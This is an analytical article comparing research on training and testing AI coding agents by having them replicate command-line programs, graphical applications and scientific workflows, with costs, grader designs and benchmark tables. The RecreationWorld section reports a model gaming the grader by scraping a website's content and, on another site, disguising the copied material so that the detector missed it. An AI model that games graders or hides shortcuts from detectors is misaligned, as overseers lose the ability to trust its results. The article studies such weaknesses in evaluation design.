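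These figures aren't directly comparable, partly because Alibaba corrected some faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro. But they suggest that the original student performed below its ability in mini-SWE-agent, and that training may have recovered some of that lost performance. This would raise scores in all eight settings even if the student learned no skill specific to copying software. Some models depend less on the scaffold; for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 39.2% and 40.2% on NL2Repo-Bench with three different scaffolds. Testing both versions of the student in another scaffold would show how much of the gain depends on mini-SWE-agent.

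### A control on a neighbouring task

*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) reports the kind of control experiment that MindForge lacks, but for a slightly different task. In its system, RepoFactory, the agent rebuilds an entire Python project from a written specification, without an original program to run. With Qwen3.8-Max as the teacher, the researchers trained one student on 10,947 whole-project trajectories. For comparison, they used the same teacher to train separate copies of the student on six existing collections of software engineering tasks, with 11,000 trajectories from each collection.

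| Training data | NL2Repo | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 23.8 | 65.8 | 42.4 | 59.7 |
| Six existing collections, lowest to highest | 22.6–25.2 | 56.2–68.8 | 36.8–42.0 | 51.3–59.7 |
| Whole projects | 46.4 | 72.2 | 47.6 | 61.0 |

On SWE-bench Pro, all six comparison students scored below the untrained model, while the student that had rebuilt whole projects improved by 5.2 points, close to MindForge's gain on the same benchmark. Imitating the stronger teacher was evidently not enough by itself, which makes it less likely that MindForge's results come from imitation alone. The results are also some evidence against familiarity with the scaffold as a full explanation, since all the RepoFactory comparisons used the same scaffold for testing.

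The comparison matches the number of trajectories but not their length, so rebuilding a project may give the student much more text to learn from than making a small change. The student may also have already had so much training on issue fixing that more of it added little. Because RepoFactory's agents work from a specification, the results support practice at building whole projects but don't test whether it helps to discover behaviour by running a reference program. A later experiment on scientific workflows compares replication data with ordinary task data at matched budgets.

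## ProgramGym: what 1,648 training environments cost and taught

*ProgramGym*, an October 2026 paper by researchers from Xiamen University and several other institutions, describes a pipeline that builds a suite of behavioural tests for each training program. It also reports a training run that used those tests to choose what the student model imitated, whereas MindForge's student learned from ungraded copies. The paper reports what the environments cost to build, which makes it possible to check Mechanize's idea that existing software could supply training tasks in bulk.

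### From 30,459 candidates to 1,648 environments

The researchers searched GitHub for projects written mainly in C, C++, Go or Rust that had at least 200 stars, which users give to projects they like. They removed duplicates, projects without a recognised licence and projects used in existing benchmarks. They then kept only those with files describing how to build the program, which left 30,459 candidates.

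An agent running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, writes two scripts for each program. The first installs the compiler and libraries and may use the internet. The second compiles the program without network access, to confirm that an agent attempting the task offline will have everything it needs. A checker rejects scripts that hide errors, because the agent needs to see an error to fix it. If the build fails, the pipeline returns the error log with a suggested fix, and the agent can make up to four attempts. One program failed to compile because a package for the OpenEXR image format was missing. The agent found the problem in the log, added the package to the first script and succeeded on its second attempt.

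Only 5.4% of the candidates became environments. Many didn't build on Linux, needed a display or took more than an hour to compile. The researchers also couldn't afford to process the whole pool. They don't say how many candidates they lost for each reason, so a larger budget might have turned a much higher share into environments.

### Writing and checking the tests

Once a program compiles, the pipeline divides its source code into modules and assigns an agent to write tests for each one. As in ProgramBench, the agent uses line coverage to find code that its tests have missed. The pipeline also traces untested code back to the commands a user could run to reach it. The agent stops when its tests cover 80% of the module, when it reaches a limit of 5 to 20 rounds, or when progress stalls.

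This guidance can correct an agent's wrong assumptions. For COLMAP, which reconstructs 3D scenes from photographs, an agent had skipped one function because it thought only a full, slow reconstruction would use it. The analysis showed that a simpler command also used it, and testing that command raised the module's coverage from 36.4% to 45.5%.

The tests must meet much the same four conditions as ProgramBench's. Each must pass on the reference program, give the same result when the pipeline runs it twice, fail on a dummy program, and break none of the strict rules in an automatic checker.

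These conditions also leave the same gaps. The checker only warns about tests that look for a very short piece of text, so weak conditions like the one in ProgramBench's DuckDB example can remain.

Some tests may also be unfair in the way the LessWrong post described, because the agents that write them can read the source code. An agent attempting the task gets little more than the README, the licence, some sample files and the reference program.

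### What the graders cost

Building the 1,648 environments took 136.77 billion tokens, or about 83 million each, and most of that went into writing tests. The environments contain 665,512 tests, an average of 404 per program and one for about every 205,000 tokens used. Only 272 projects came with a test suite, and tests adapted from those suites make up 1.5% of the total. The reference program provides the correct outputs, but the agents still have to read the code, choose the inputs, decide what to compare and repair faulty tests.

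The researchers don't give a cost in dollars, but DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists prices for the model they used. A million tokens cost from $0.007 for stored input (text the service has recently processed) to $1.32 for output at peak hours, so an average environment would cost between $0.58 and $110. The true cost is probably near the bottom of that range, because an agent resends its earlier text to the model at every step. If 90% of the tokens were stored input, 8% new input and 2% output, an environment would cost about $3 at off-peak prices, and the whole set about $5,000. At the lower prices that another DeepSeek page lists for V4-Flash, the same mix would cost about $1.60 per environment. These estimates leave out the researchers' time, the computers that compiled the programs and ran the tests, and probably the tokens spent on candidates that failed.

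The grader is therefore cheap. Even $110 is well below the $500 that Mechanize considered the least a laboratory could sensibly pay for a task. Using an environment can take far more tokens than building it. MindForge's trained model used an average of 58.2 million tokens per attempt at a ProgramBench task. If both projects count tokens the same way, a group of 16 such attempts would use about 11 times as many tokens as building the average ProgramGym environment.

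On average, the tests run 73% of a program's code. The median is 82%, partly because the agents stop at 80%. The researchers attribute the low figures for some programs to code that nobody can reach by running the program from outside. That is probably part of the reason, but the COLMAP example shows that an agent can also overlook reachable code.

### How far the supply goes

Mechanize estimated that reinforcement learning would need tasks that would take a person about 10,000 years of continuous work. Nobody has timed people on ProgramGym's tasks, so 160 hours to copy each program, or about a month of full-time work, is an assumption.

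| Programs | Number | Task time, in years of continuous work |
|---|---|---|
| Finished environments | 1,648 | 30 |
| All candidates | 30,459 | 556 |
| Needed to reach Mechanize's estimate | 547,500 | 10,000 |

The assumption of 160 hours may be generous. *ProgramGym* rates the size of each program with the score

ξ = log₁₀ ℓ + log₁₀(1 + r) − 2,

where ℓ is the number of lines of code and r is the number of other software components the program needs in order to run. It classes 1,492 programs as easy, with a score below 2, 151 as medium and only five as hard, with a score of at least 4. A score below 2 means that ℓ × (1 + r) is less than 10,000, so at least nine in ten of the programs have fewer than 10,000 lines. The average of 11,049 lines is higher only because a few programs are very large.

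The main obstacle to meeting Mechanize's estimate is finding enough suitable programs, not money. The estimate implies 547,500 programs of this size, and even at $110 each, that many environments would cost about $60 million. If the true requirement were ten times lower, 54,750 programs would be enough, which is less than twice the number of candidates.

Larger programs would help, but for 1,648 programs to hold 10,000 years of work, each would have to represent about 53,000 hours, or 27 working years. The researchers favoured small programs because today's models rarely succeed on tasks far beyond their abilities, and failed attempts provide little to imitate. Better models will make larger programs more useful for training, but graders for larger programs will cost more because they need more tests and tokens.

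Developers could also turn single features into tasks. This would mainly let agents train on programs that are still too hard to copy whole. The pipeline already writes separate tests for each module, which is part of what these tasks need. But dividing a 1,000-hour program into ten features doesn't create more than 1,000 hours of practice, and it gives up the long tasks that made replication attractive.

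Asking for each program in five languages would raise the nominal total further, to about 150 years for the finished environments and 2,800 for all the candidates, and the same tests could grade every version. The additional practice would be less useful than those figures suggest, because each program's behaviour stays the same and only the code changes.

The pipeline also leaves out software that needs a display, which includes most commercial applications and games. Copying such software would require a grader that can operate an interface and judge what appears on the screen. Less popular projects and other programming languages could supply many more command-line programs, although the less popular projects may have poorer documentation.

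The advantage of replication is the length of its tasks more than their number. Chen and colleagues mention SWE-universe, a collection of more than 800,000 environments in which agents work on existing code. At an hour each, these would provide about 91 years of work, three times ProgramGym's total. Smaller tasks like these might be an easier source if only the total amount of practice mattered, but they are short. According to Chen and colleagues, 95% of trajectories in earlier training sets of this general kind fit within 32,000 tokens, while MindForge's averaged 177,000.

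### Training and scaffold compared

For training data, the researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 attempt all 1,648 tasks in Claude Code and selected trajectories by pass rate, though they don't state the threshold. Claude Code condenses or restarts its conversation when it gets too long, so one attempt can produce many segments. The student, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, trained on 64,505 of these segments for two passes. The teacher had also written the tests, so behaviour it tends to overlook may be missing from both its copies and the tests that grade them.

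The researchers also built a scaffold, Program-Agent, which has the same model work as an analyst and an implementer in separate sessions. The analyst runs the reference program and writes down how it behaves. The implementer writes the copy from these notes and can't run the reference program. The analyst then compares the two programs and lists the differences for the implementer to fix. After each round of implementation, the scaffold compiles a clean copy of the code and, if repeated attempts fail, returns to the last version that worked. The main experiments allow five rounds.

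The table shows the results on ProgramBench's 200 tasks.

| Model | Scaffold | Average pass rate | Almost resolved | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 34.87% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | Claude Code | 42.84% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Program-Agent | 55.71% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | Program-Agent | 56.25% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 (teacher) | Claude Code | 57.68% | 4.5% | 0% |
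| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 (teacher) | Program-Agent | 58.97% | 5.0% | 0% |

In Claude Code, training raised the student's average pass rate by 7.97 points, but the number of almost resolved tasks fell from seven to three. With such small numbers, that could be chance. The share of tasks on which the student passed at least 75% of the tests also fell, from 18.0% to 9.5%, and chance is a less likely explanation for that drop. The share on which it passed at least half rose only from 40.5% to 43.5%. Most of the average gain therefore probably came from programs that the untrained model had barely reproduced.

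The student seems to have become better at producing a partly working copy and worse at finishing one. Mechanize hoped that replication would teach models not to settle for work that only looks good enough, but this result suggests the opposite. The student may have learned to stop too early because the teacher rarely finished its copies either. Reinforcement learning that rewards only complete copies might have a different effect, as long as the model sometimes produces one.

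Program-Agent helped far more than training. It raised the untrained model's pass rate by 20.84 points, to within two points of the teacher's pass rate in Claude Code, and increased the number of almost resolved tasks from 7 to 11. Most of the benefit came from repeated comparison and revision. The trained model scored 43.49% with one round of implementation, about the same as in Claude Code, and 54.13% with three. Even with five rounds, it wrote fewer output tokens than the untrained model did in Claude Code, so writing more doesn't explain the improvement.

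When the model ran in Program-Agent, training added only 0.54 points. Training and the scaffold may correct some of the same weaknesses, such as submitting a program that doesn't compile or lacks major features. There was also little left to gain from this teacher, because a student that imitates another model usually doesn't do much better than that model. All the training trajectories came from Claude Code, so the student wasn't trained on the two roles in Program-Agent either. Training on trajectories from Program-Agent, or with a stronger teacher, would help separate these explanations.

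The teacher gained only 1.29 points from Program-Agent. Stronger models may already do much of what the scaffold requires, so its advantage may shrink as models improve.

These results favour improving the scaffold if the only goal is better copies from a small model. They are weaker evidence on whether replication is good training. Program-Agent's reviews require a reference program to compare against, so they can't be used on tasks without one. A model that had learned to check its work carefully might still do so on such tasks. *ProgramGym* provides no evidence on this, because all its performance results, including those in the appendices, come from ProgramBench.

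### Filtered and unfiltered training data

*ProgramGym* criticises MindForge's unfiltered approach because a student may learn from a copy that behaves wrongly. Filtering by pass rate, however, favours easy tasks, as rejection sampling usually does.

| | MindForge | ProgramGym |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 |
| Teacher's pass rate on ProgramBench | 64.60% | 57.68% |
| Student | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B |
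| Scaffold | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
| Training data | 973 trajectories | 64,505 segments |
| Passes through the data | 8 | 2 |
| Student before training | 37.98% | 34.87% |
| Student after training | 49.51% | 42.84% |
| Gain in percentage points | 11.53 | 7.97 |

The student that trained on unfiltered data gained more, but this doesn't show that filtering is useless or harmful, because MindForge had a stronger teacher and the two projects also differed in their students, scaffolds and amounts of training. MindForge closed 43% of the gap between student and teacher and ProgramGym closed 35%, so the results are somewhat closer by that measure. The starting scores are also hard to compare. The newer Qwen model scored lower before training than the older one, possibly because it used a different scaffold.

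ProgramGym explains that a direct comparison wasn't possible because MindForge's environments and trajectories weren't available, although Chen and colleagues had said they were releasing them. But the ProgramGym researchers could have tested the filter without MindForge's data by training a second student on an equally large random sample of their own teacher's attempts. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much the tests improved the training data. Neither project tried reinforcement learning, which would require the tests.

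## RecreationWorld: copying applications with a graphical interface

ProgramBench, MirrorCode, MindForge and ProgramGym all use command-line programs, but people operate most commercial software through windows, menus and buttons. *RecreationWorld* (Bai, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a September paper from Alibaba, extends replication to such applications. The researchers built RecreationBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks. They also trained two models on attempts at similar tasks and tested them on other kinds of work, including operating desktop applications, whereas MindForge's transfer tests were all programming tasks. But the grader needs more human work than a command-line grader and relies partly on a model's judgement.

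### Learning by using the application

The agent receives a short prompt, a running application and a computer with programming tools. It has no specification, so it has to click, type and open menus to find out what the application does. It then writes its own version, runs it, looks at the result and returns to either the code or the original application. It has up to 20 hours and decides when to explore, write or check.

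Agents switch often between using the interface and editing code. Claude Opus 4.8 made a median of 282.5 tool calls per attempt and switched about nine times per 100 calls. Tasks in *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of work on a computer, also combine the two activities, but the same model switched only 1.6 times per 100 calls on them. The model's ProgramBench attempts were longer but involved no graphical interface.

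RecreationBench has 50 tasks each for Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web. The desktop and Android applications are open-source projects that work without a login or an online service. The median Android application has about 15,000 lines of code. The researchers wrote 44 of the 50 websites themselves, partly so they could publish them freely. The web tasks are therefore weaker evidence that existing software can supply the material for such tasks.

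Alibaba introduced an earlier version of the benchmark when it announced its model Qwen3.8-Max. Bai and colleagues have since changed the applications and rewritten the tests, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

### Reading a window automatically

A command-line program prints text that a grader can compare directly, but a graphical application changes what is on the screen. Each test therefore starts the copy in a fixed state, sometimes with a file already installed, and repeats a sequence of clicks and keystrokes. It then checks the result in one or both of two ways.

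Programmatic checks use the accessibility interface, which screen readers for blind people use to read a window's contents. It gives the grader details such as the text of a label or the state of a checkbox. Each operating system has its own version, such as UI Automation on Windows. On the web, the grader reads the structure of the page instead.

Visual checks cover what this interface leaves out, such as colours, layout and drawings. The grader takes a screenshot and gives it to Alibaba's model Qwen3.7-Plus with a statement of what the screen should show. The model then classifies the statement as true or false.

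One test uses Logbert, a Windows program for viewing log files. The grader loads a log of ten messages (five Info, three Error and two Debug) and selects the Statistic tab, where Logbert draws a pie chart. The programmatic check looks for the labels 50%, 30% and 20% and counts the labels. It also fails the copy if a label reads 17%, which would be correct for a log with one message at each of Logbert's six levels. A copy that always drew the same chart could not pass both this test and a test on that other log. The visual check covers the relative sizes of the slices and the message counts in the legend.

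The two checks catch different mistakes. If a copy calculated the percentages correctly but drew three equal slices, only the visual check would catch the error. The programmatic check can also fail a copy that looks right. If the copy painted the percentages as part of the picture instead of creating text labels, a user would see the right numbers, but UI Automation would probably find no text. The grade therefore depends more on how the agent built the copy than it would with a command-line grader. This may matter in practice because agents often change the toolkit that draws the interface. On Windows, when the original application was built outside Microsoft's .NET family, half the copies used .NET toolkits.

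Sometimes only the visual check tests the answer. In a test of Arity, an Android calculator, the grader enters x^2. The programmatic check requires only that a graph appears and that the numeric result is blank, so a straight line would pass. The judge checks whether the screen shows a U-shaped parabola.

### An objective and free answer key?

Bai and colleagues call the reward objective because the expected results come from running the original application. This is largely true of the programmatic checks, but the overall score averages the programmatic and visual scores, so half of it depends on the judge.

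The judge only has to compare a picture with a statement that already contains the right answer, which is easier than deciding whether a whole program is good. It can still misread the picture, and the paper doesn't report how often it agrees with people. Even a small error rate would matter for a reward that requires every check to pass. If the judge were wrong 5% of the time, independently on each check, a perfect copy with 35 visual checks would pass them all only 17% of the time. The researchers avoid this problem when they count complete copies by using only the programmatic checks.

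The tests also take human work. As in ProgramBench, AI agents with access to the source code write the tests, and the pipeline discards any that the original application doesn't pass reliably. For websites, it also discards scripted tests that every model in a trial group passes. People then inspect every remaining test and its run on the original to confirm that the steps and expected results are valid and unambiguous. They repair or remove tests that don't meet this standard.

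The paper gives no figure for this work, but a rough estimate is 500 hours. One Android application has 85 programmatic and 35 visual checks. If that is typical, the 250 tasks have about 30,000 checks, and the estimate allows one minute to review each. People need to review each task only once, after which the grader can score any number of attempts, but reviewing thousands of training tasks would still take a lot of time. The researchers describe the human review for the benchmark but don't say whether people also checked the tests for the training applications. If nobody did, the training relied on less reliable tests than the benchmark.

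On average, 94.2% of the finished tests check the outcome of an action rather than just whether something appears on the screen, and 77% require moving beyond the starting screen. But only 40.7% require one exact result, so a copy can differ somewhat from the original and still pass many of the tests.

Websites have the further weakness that the agent can read a page's code, because a browser has to download it to display the page. On the other platforms the agent can't read the original's code, although on Android it could in principle recover the installed application. In one attempt, Gemini 3.7 Flash downloaded the content of 62 pages from a site called Ablira and wrote a program that displayed it. This earned a programmatic score of 72.7%. A detector identifies this kind of copying and limits the task's overall score to 10%.

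On another site, Kartova, the same model stored the original pages, then deleted them after rereading the rules. It then extracted the headings, paragraphs and images into a file in a custom format. The detector missed this, and the attempt kept its programmatic score of 54.8% and visual score of 14.6%. A model trained by reinforcement learning on this reward might learn to disguise copied material instead of rebuilding the site.

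### Training on 35,000 attempts

For training, the researchers collected other open-source graphical applications from GitHub and removed any that overlapped with the evaluation tasks. Qwen3.8-Max tried to copy them, and the researchers kept the trajectories that scored high on the tests. They selected 7,000 from each of the five platforms, 35,000 in total, and fine-tuned two models on them.

One student, Qwen3.7-Plus, was already a fully trained model. The other, Qwen-Flash-CPT, was an internal model that had received additional pre-training, and it may have had much more to learn about general agent skills.

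The paper doesn't give the number of training applications or the score a trajectory needed to be selected. If the 35,000 trajectories came from many attempts at a few hundred applications, rather than from thousands of applications, they would be weaker evidence that existing software supplies abundant practice. The score threshold matters because the teacher, Qwen3.8-Max, averages 34.8% on RecreationBench and passes at least 90% of the programmatic checks on only 2% of tasks. Unless the training applications were much easier, few of the selected copies could have been close to complete.

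Producing such trajectories is expensive. In a separate comparison on the Windows tasks, an attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 took 4.12 hours on average and cost an estimated $90.50. When the agent could write short programs that combined several clicks and observations, the cost fell to $41.58 and the copies were about as good. At that price, 35,000 attempts would cost about $1.5 million, not counting rejected attempts. Alibaba used its own model and may have paid much less.

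### Results on other kinds of work

The researchers tested both students on five outside benchmarks at several points during training.

| Benchmark | The agent's task | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | Copy a command-line program | 200 | Average share of tests passed |
| GameCraft-Bench | Build a playable game in a game engine | 140 | GPT-5.5 grades the game's mechanics, content and appearance |
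| Vision2Web | Build a website from visual designs | 193 | GPT-5.4 helps grade appearance and, on harder tasks, function |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Complete long tasks in desktop applications | 108 | Partial credit, with GPT-5.5 making some of the checks |
| WeaveBench | Complete work that needs both an interface and code | 114 | GPT-5.5 grades the attempt and checks for shortcuts |

Both students finished with higher scores on all five benchmarks than they had at their first measured checkpoint (a saved version of the model). The largest gain was 17.9 percentage points, though scores sometimes fell from one checkpoint to the next.

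ProgramBench also tests replication, so the gain there mainly shows that practice with graphical applications helps with copying command-line programs. Vision2Web also gives the agent something to match, though in the form of designs instead of a working site. The results on OSWorld 2.0 and WeaveBench are better evidence of transfer, because the agent doesn't have to reproduce an application. In one WeaveBench task, for example, the agent has to diagnose a delay from a graphical display of a system's activity and then change a time limit from the command line. According to *A long-horizon, real-world benchmark for computer-use agents with hybrid interfaces*, a WeaveBench attempt gets no credit if it uses any of nine kinds of shortcut, such as fake screenshots or hard-coded measurements. The gain on WeaveBench is therefore unlikely to come from simply learning to make results look right.

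Each student attempted each task only once per checkpoint, so a gain of a few points on one benchmark could be luck. But chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. All ten comparisons showed an improvement, which would happen once in 1,024 times if each score were independently as likely to fall as to rise. Even on the smallest benchmark, variation between attempts would give the difference between two checkpoints a standard error of at most about 6.8 points, far less than a gain of 17.9 points.

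A larger problem is that the researchers measure gains from the first checkpoint they tested, which may not be the model as it was before any training on copying. Fine-tuning can temporarily make a finished model worse, for instance by disrupting behavior it had already learned. If the first checkpoint came during such a dip, part of the reported gain would be recovery from it. If it came after a rapid early improvement, the reported gain would be too small. Budgets and scaffold versions also differed between some runs, so Bai and colleagues call the results exploratory.

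As with MindForge, the students imitated a stronger teacher, and no control group imitated the same teacher on other tasks. Surge AI, which sells training data, reports that training a model on office work, with no software engineering material, raised its score on SWE-Bench Pro by 5.8 points, almost exactly as much as copying programs did in MindForge. The models and training differed, and Surge AI has an interest in showing that its data is widely useful. But if this result holds, a gain on an unfamiliar benchmark may come from general practice at long tasks rather than from copying software.

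Alibaba's researchers may have had suitable material for a control, because several of them also worked on *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues), a dataset of 32,122 automatically checkable tasks in which agents use computers. They could have had the same teacher attempt those tasks, then trained another copy of each student on an equal amount of the resulting text. If copying applications produced larger gains on OSWorld 2.0 and WeaveBench than those tasks did, that would be strong evidence for replication, especially since the control data would resemble the benchmarks more closely than the copying data would.

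The students' behaviour changed along with their scores. On ProgramBench, a larger share of their commands ran tests or scripts they had written. On GameCraft-Bench and Vision2Web, they looked more often at images of their own output. On the two computer-use benchmarks, they used the graphical interface more. Copying an application should require these habits, but the students might also have learned them by imitating the teacher on any task that involved building something and checking it. The researchers don't claim that these changes caused the gains in scores.

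The paper doesn't report how the trained students performed on RecreationBench. Those results would have shown how much the students improved at copying graphical applications, and whether their gains elsewhere were large or small by comparison.

### How leading models perform

Bai and colleagues tested ten models on RecreationBench. The table shows the five best, and Qwen3.7-Plus before the additional training.

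| Model | Programmatic score | Visual score | Average | Tasks with at least 90% of programmatic score | Tasks with 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% | 57.9% | 58.1% | 17.6% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.0% | 42.3% | 44.2% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.6% | 43.5% | 42.1% | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 39.0% | 34.5% | 36.7% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 35.5% | 34.1% | 34.8% | 2.0% | 0% |
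| Qwen3.7-Plus | 9.2% | 9.1% | 9.2% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra passed every programmatic check on seven of the 250 tasks, and none of those seven was a website. The best model on ProgramBench had almost resolved 70.5% of that benchmark's tasks by October. The measures differ, but leading models evidently still had much more to learn from graphical applications than from ProgramBench. Models so rarely produce complete copies that training on these tasks would need partial credit.

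Copies usually reproduce what a window contains better than what happens when someone uses it. For four models tested on Ubuntu, macOS, Windows and Android, tests of the interface's structure had the highest pass rate of any category in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and platform. The weakest category always involved buttons, calculations or other interactions, and scored 9.1 to 34.4 points below structure. On websites, scores for static content were 28.2 to 36.7 points higher than for interaction.

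PhotoCollage, an Ubuntu program for arranging pictures, shows how such a fault can escape notice. Claude Opus 5 rotated a photo in its copy of the program and then selected Undo. The pictures returned to their earlier arrangement, but the photo stayed rotated because the copy's undo history had saved only the arrangement. The fault appeared only when someone performed those two actions in that order. Claude noticed it in a screenshot and changed the code to save each photo's rotation as well.

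Agents often miss such faults because they try too few inputs. Across the four models, agents entered two different values in the same field of the original application in only 13.4% to 17.0% of attempts. Trying only one value is like testing wc only on ordinary files. A copy of Logbert that showed the right chart for one log could still calculate the percentages incorrectly for another.

Experimenting more with the original application helped GPT-6 Astra produce one of its best copies, of an Android pedometer. The agent entered step counts of 0, 1, 1,000, 10,000 and 1,234, changed the user's weight and gender, and restarted the application to see what it had saved. These experiments revealed how the original converted and rounded energy values. The copy passed all 85 programmatic checks and 34 of the 35 visual checks.

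Agents also often submit a copy that they haven't checked since their last edit. The four models restarted and inspected the copy after the final edit in only 23.6% to 47.5% of attempts. Qwen3.8-Max did so most often, but GPT-6 Astra scored much higher despite doing so in only 29.1% of attempts, so checking alone doesn't produce a good copy. GPT-6 Astra stood out more for how widely it explored the original, seeing an average of 5.2 different windows per attempt, against 2.2 for Qwen3.8-Max. The student models trained on Qwen3.8-Max's work may therefore have learned to check their output from a teacher that explored relatively little.

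As on ProgramBench, the copies were much smaller than the originals. On the desktop platforms and Android, the median copy had 16.9% as many lines of code. More code didn't mean a better copy, since GPT-6 Astra wrote the shortest programs on four of the five platforms. Direct copying from memory doesn't seem to explain the scores. After the researchers removed common phrases, no copy shared more than 3.2% of the original's lines, although this comparison can't detect code that a model remembered but rewrote.

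### Understanding the rules and building the copy

An agent can fail a test on RecreationBench because it misunderstood the original or because it understood it but wrote faulty code, and the result doesn't distinguish the two. *GameReplica* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates them by requiring the agent to submit both a working copy of a web game and a list of the game's rules. The benchmark has 125 tasks, made up of 25 games at five difficulty levels each. The agent learns about a game only by taking actions and looking at screenshots. The grader scores the rules, the implementation and the appearance separately.

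Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.6% overall, and the other five models scored between 4.0% and 43.0%. The same Claude model averaged 31.1% on RecreationBench, but the tasks and scoring differ too much to conclude that games are easier. The separate scores could be useful for training because they help distinguish agents that need practice at exploring, having got the rules wrong, from those that need practice at programming, having got the rules right but built a broken game.

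Showing the agent only screenshots also prevents the copying that RecreationWorld's websites allow. *SWE-Recreation* (Xu and Yu, 2026) applies the same restriction to 28 websites and 26 Android applications, so the agent can't read the page's code. It lists which behaviour lies outside each task, so the agent has less need to guess what the grader expects. Among five leading systems, the best weighted score was 0.530, and the highest share of requirements fully reproduced was 22.9%. However, this design relies even more on a judge, because a fixed judge grades all the work from screenshots.

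## Scientific workflows: replication data against ordinary task data

MindForge and RecreationWorld compared their student models only before and after training, so imitating a stronger model on any long task might have produced the same gains. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison with ordinary task data. The researchers, from Tencent and several universities, trained some copies of one model on replication tasks and others on ordinary terminal tasks, which an agent completes from the command line.

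### From workflow to task

In the replication tasks, an agent rebuilds a workflow, a program that runs existing software with chosen settings and collects the results. The collection, Software Workflows Reconstruction (SWR), has 3,000 tasks from 500 workflows and covers 46 families of software, including the fluid simulator OpenFOAM and the circuit design program KiCad.

One workflow uses OpenSCAD, a program for designing solid objects in code, to make a box with a snap-on lid. A workflow like this becomes a task in four steps:

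1. A person writes the reference workflow and lists its inputs and their permitted ranges. For the box, one input is the height.
2. A script picks combinations of inputs and divides them into public examples and hidden tests, on average 5.2 and 2.8 per task. The box has a height of 16 mm in one public example and 21 mm in a hidden test.
3. The script runs the workflow twice on each combination, confirms that the results agree and stores them as the correct outputs.
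4. It confirms that the outputs depend on the inputs, that the reference workflow passes the tests and that three ways of reusing public outputs fail. One of these returns the output for the most similar public input, which here might be a box of the wrong height.

About a fifth of the candidate workflows failed these checks. Each accepted workflow produced six tasks with different inputs. Two people spent 336 hours on the whole collection, or about 40 minutes per accepted workflow and seven minutes per task.

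### Learning from fixed examples

The agent gets an instruction, a description of the inputs, the public examples and a computer with the necessary software. It has to write a program that accepts any permitted inputs and returns the required values or files. It can check its program against the public examples, but it can't read or run the reference workflow.

This means the agent doesn't have to choose informative inputs, as it does in ProgramBench. It also has less to rebuild, because it can use the installed software unless the instruction forbids it. It has to recreate the design of the box, not OpenSCAD itself.

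The grader requires exact matches for categories, yes-or-no values and whole numbers. It allows small differences in decimal numbers, by default up to one part in 10,000. It compares shapes by their geometry. In trials, it accepted an object that had only been moved but rejected one that was 2% too large. An attempt succeeds only if every required value is right for every hidden input and the program passes the checks for shortcuts.

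Seven of the eight leading models that attempted the box produced a flat plate as thick as the box's walls. The plates were valid 3D files, so a grader that checked only the file format would have accepted them. Only GPT-5.6 Sol produced the box and lid at the right height.

The grader allows for harmless differences, which makes it harder to build than one that compares text. In a blind review of 200 outputs, half of them deliberately made wrong, it agreed with people on 196. In a larger audit, it wrongly rejected six of 24 correct shapes because they described the same surface with different triangles.

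### Equal amounts of training

The teacher, Qwen3.8-Max, solved 22.8% of the tasks on its first attempt and 27.9% at least once in three attempts. Li and colleagues kept 1,422 successful trajectories and sampled them with repetition to make 3,000 training entries. The student, Qwen3.8-27B, was trained to reproduce the 88.48 million tokens the teacher had written in those entries.

The researchers then trained fresh copies of the student on four existing collections of terminal tasks, using the same number of tokens each time. They tested every model on four benchmarks:

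- Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, such as compiling code, training models and configuring systems.
- Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a later version, on which the untrained student solved almost nothing.
- Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench gives partial credit on long tasks.
- SWR100 consists of 100 SWR tasks that the teacher had failed three times. The researchers kept these tasks out of training, but not other tasks from the same workflows.

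The table gives the mean score in percent and the standard deviation over three runs.

| Training data | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench | SWR100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.94 ± 1.30 | 0.51 ± 0.87 | 20.67 ± 1.15 | 1.33 ± 0.58 |
| OpenThoughts-Agent-v1 | 49.06 ± 1.30 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 22.67 ± 1.53 | 1.67 ± 0.58 |
| TMax | 49.44 ± 2.25 | 1.01 ± 0.87 | 20.67 ± 1.53 | 1.33 ± 0.58 |
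| LiteCoder-Terminal | 48.69 ± 1.72 | 0.51 ± 0.87 | 23.00 ± 1.00 | 1.00 ± 1.00 |
| Nemotron-Terminal | 47.19 ± 1.12 | 0.51 ± 0.87 | 23.67 ± 1.15 | 1.33 ± 1.53 |
| SWR | 53.56 ± 0.65 | 3.54 ± 0.87 | 27.67 ± 0.58 | 3.33 ± 0.58 |
| SWR's gain over no training | 5.62 | 3.03 | 7.00 | 2.00 |
| SWR's lead over the best other collection | 4.12 | 2.53 | 4.00 | 1.66 |

The same amount of imitation on other terminal tasks helped much less than SWR, so the gain from SWR doesn't come from additional training alone. A before-and-after comparison would have included only the rows for no training and SWR, so it couldn't have shown this. On the three outside benchmarks, every SWR run scored higher than all 12 runs with other data. On SWR100, one Nemotron-Terminal run tied with the two lower-scoring SWR runs.

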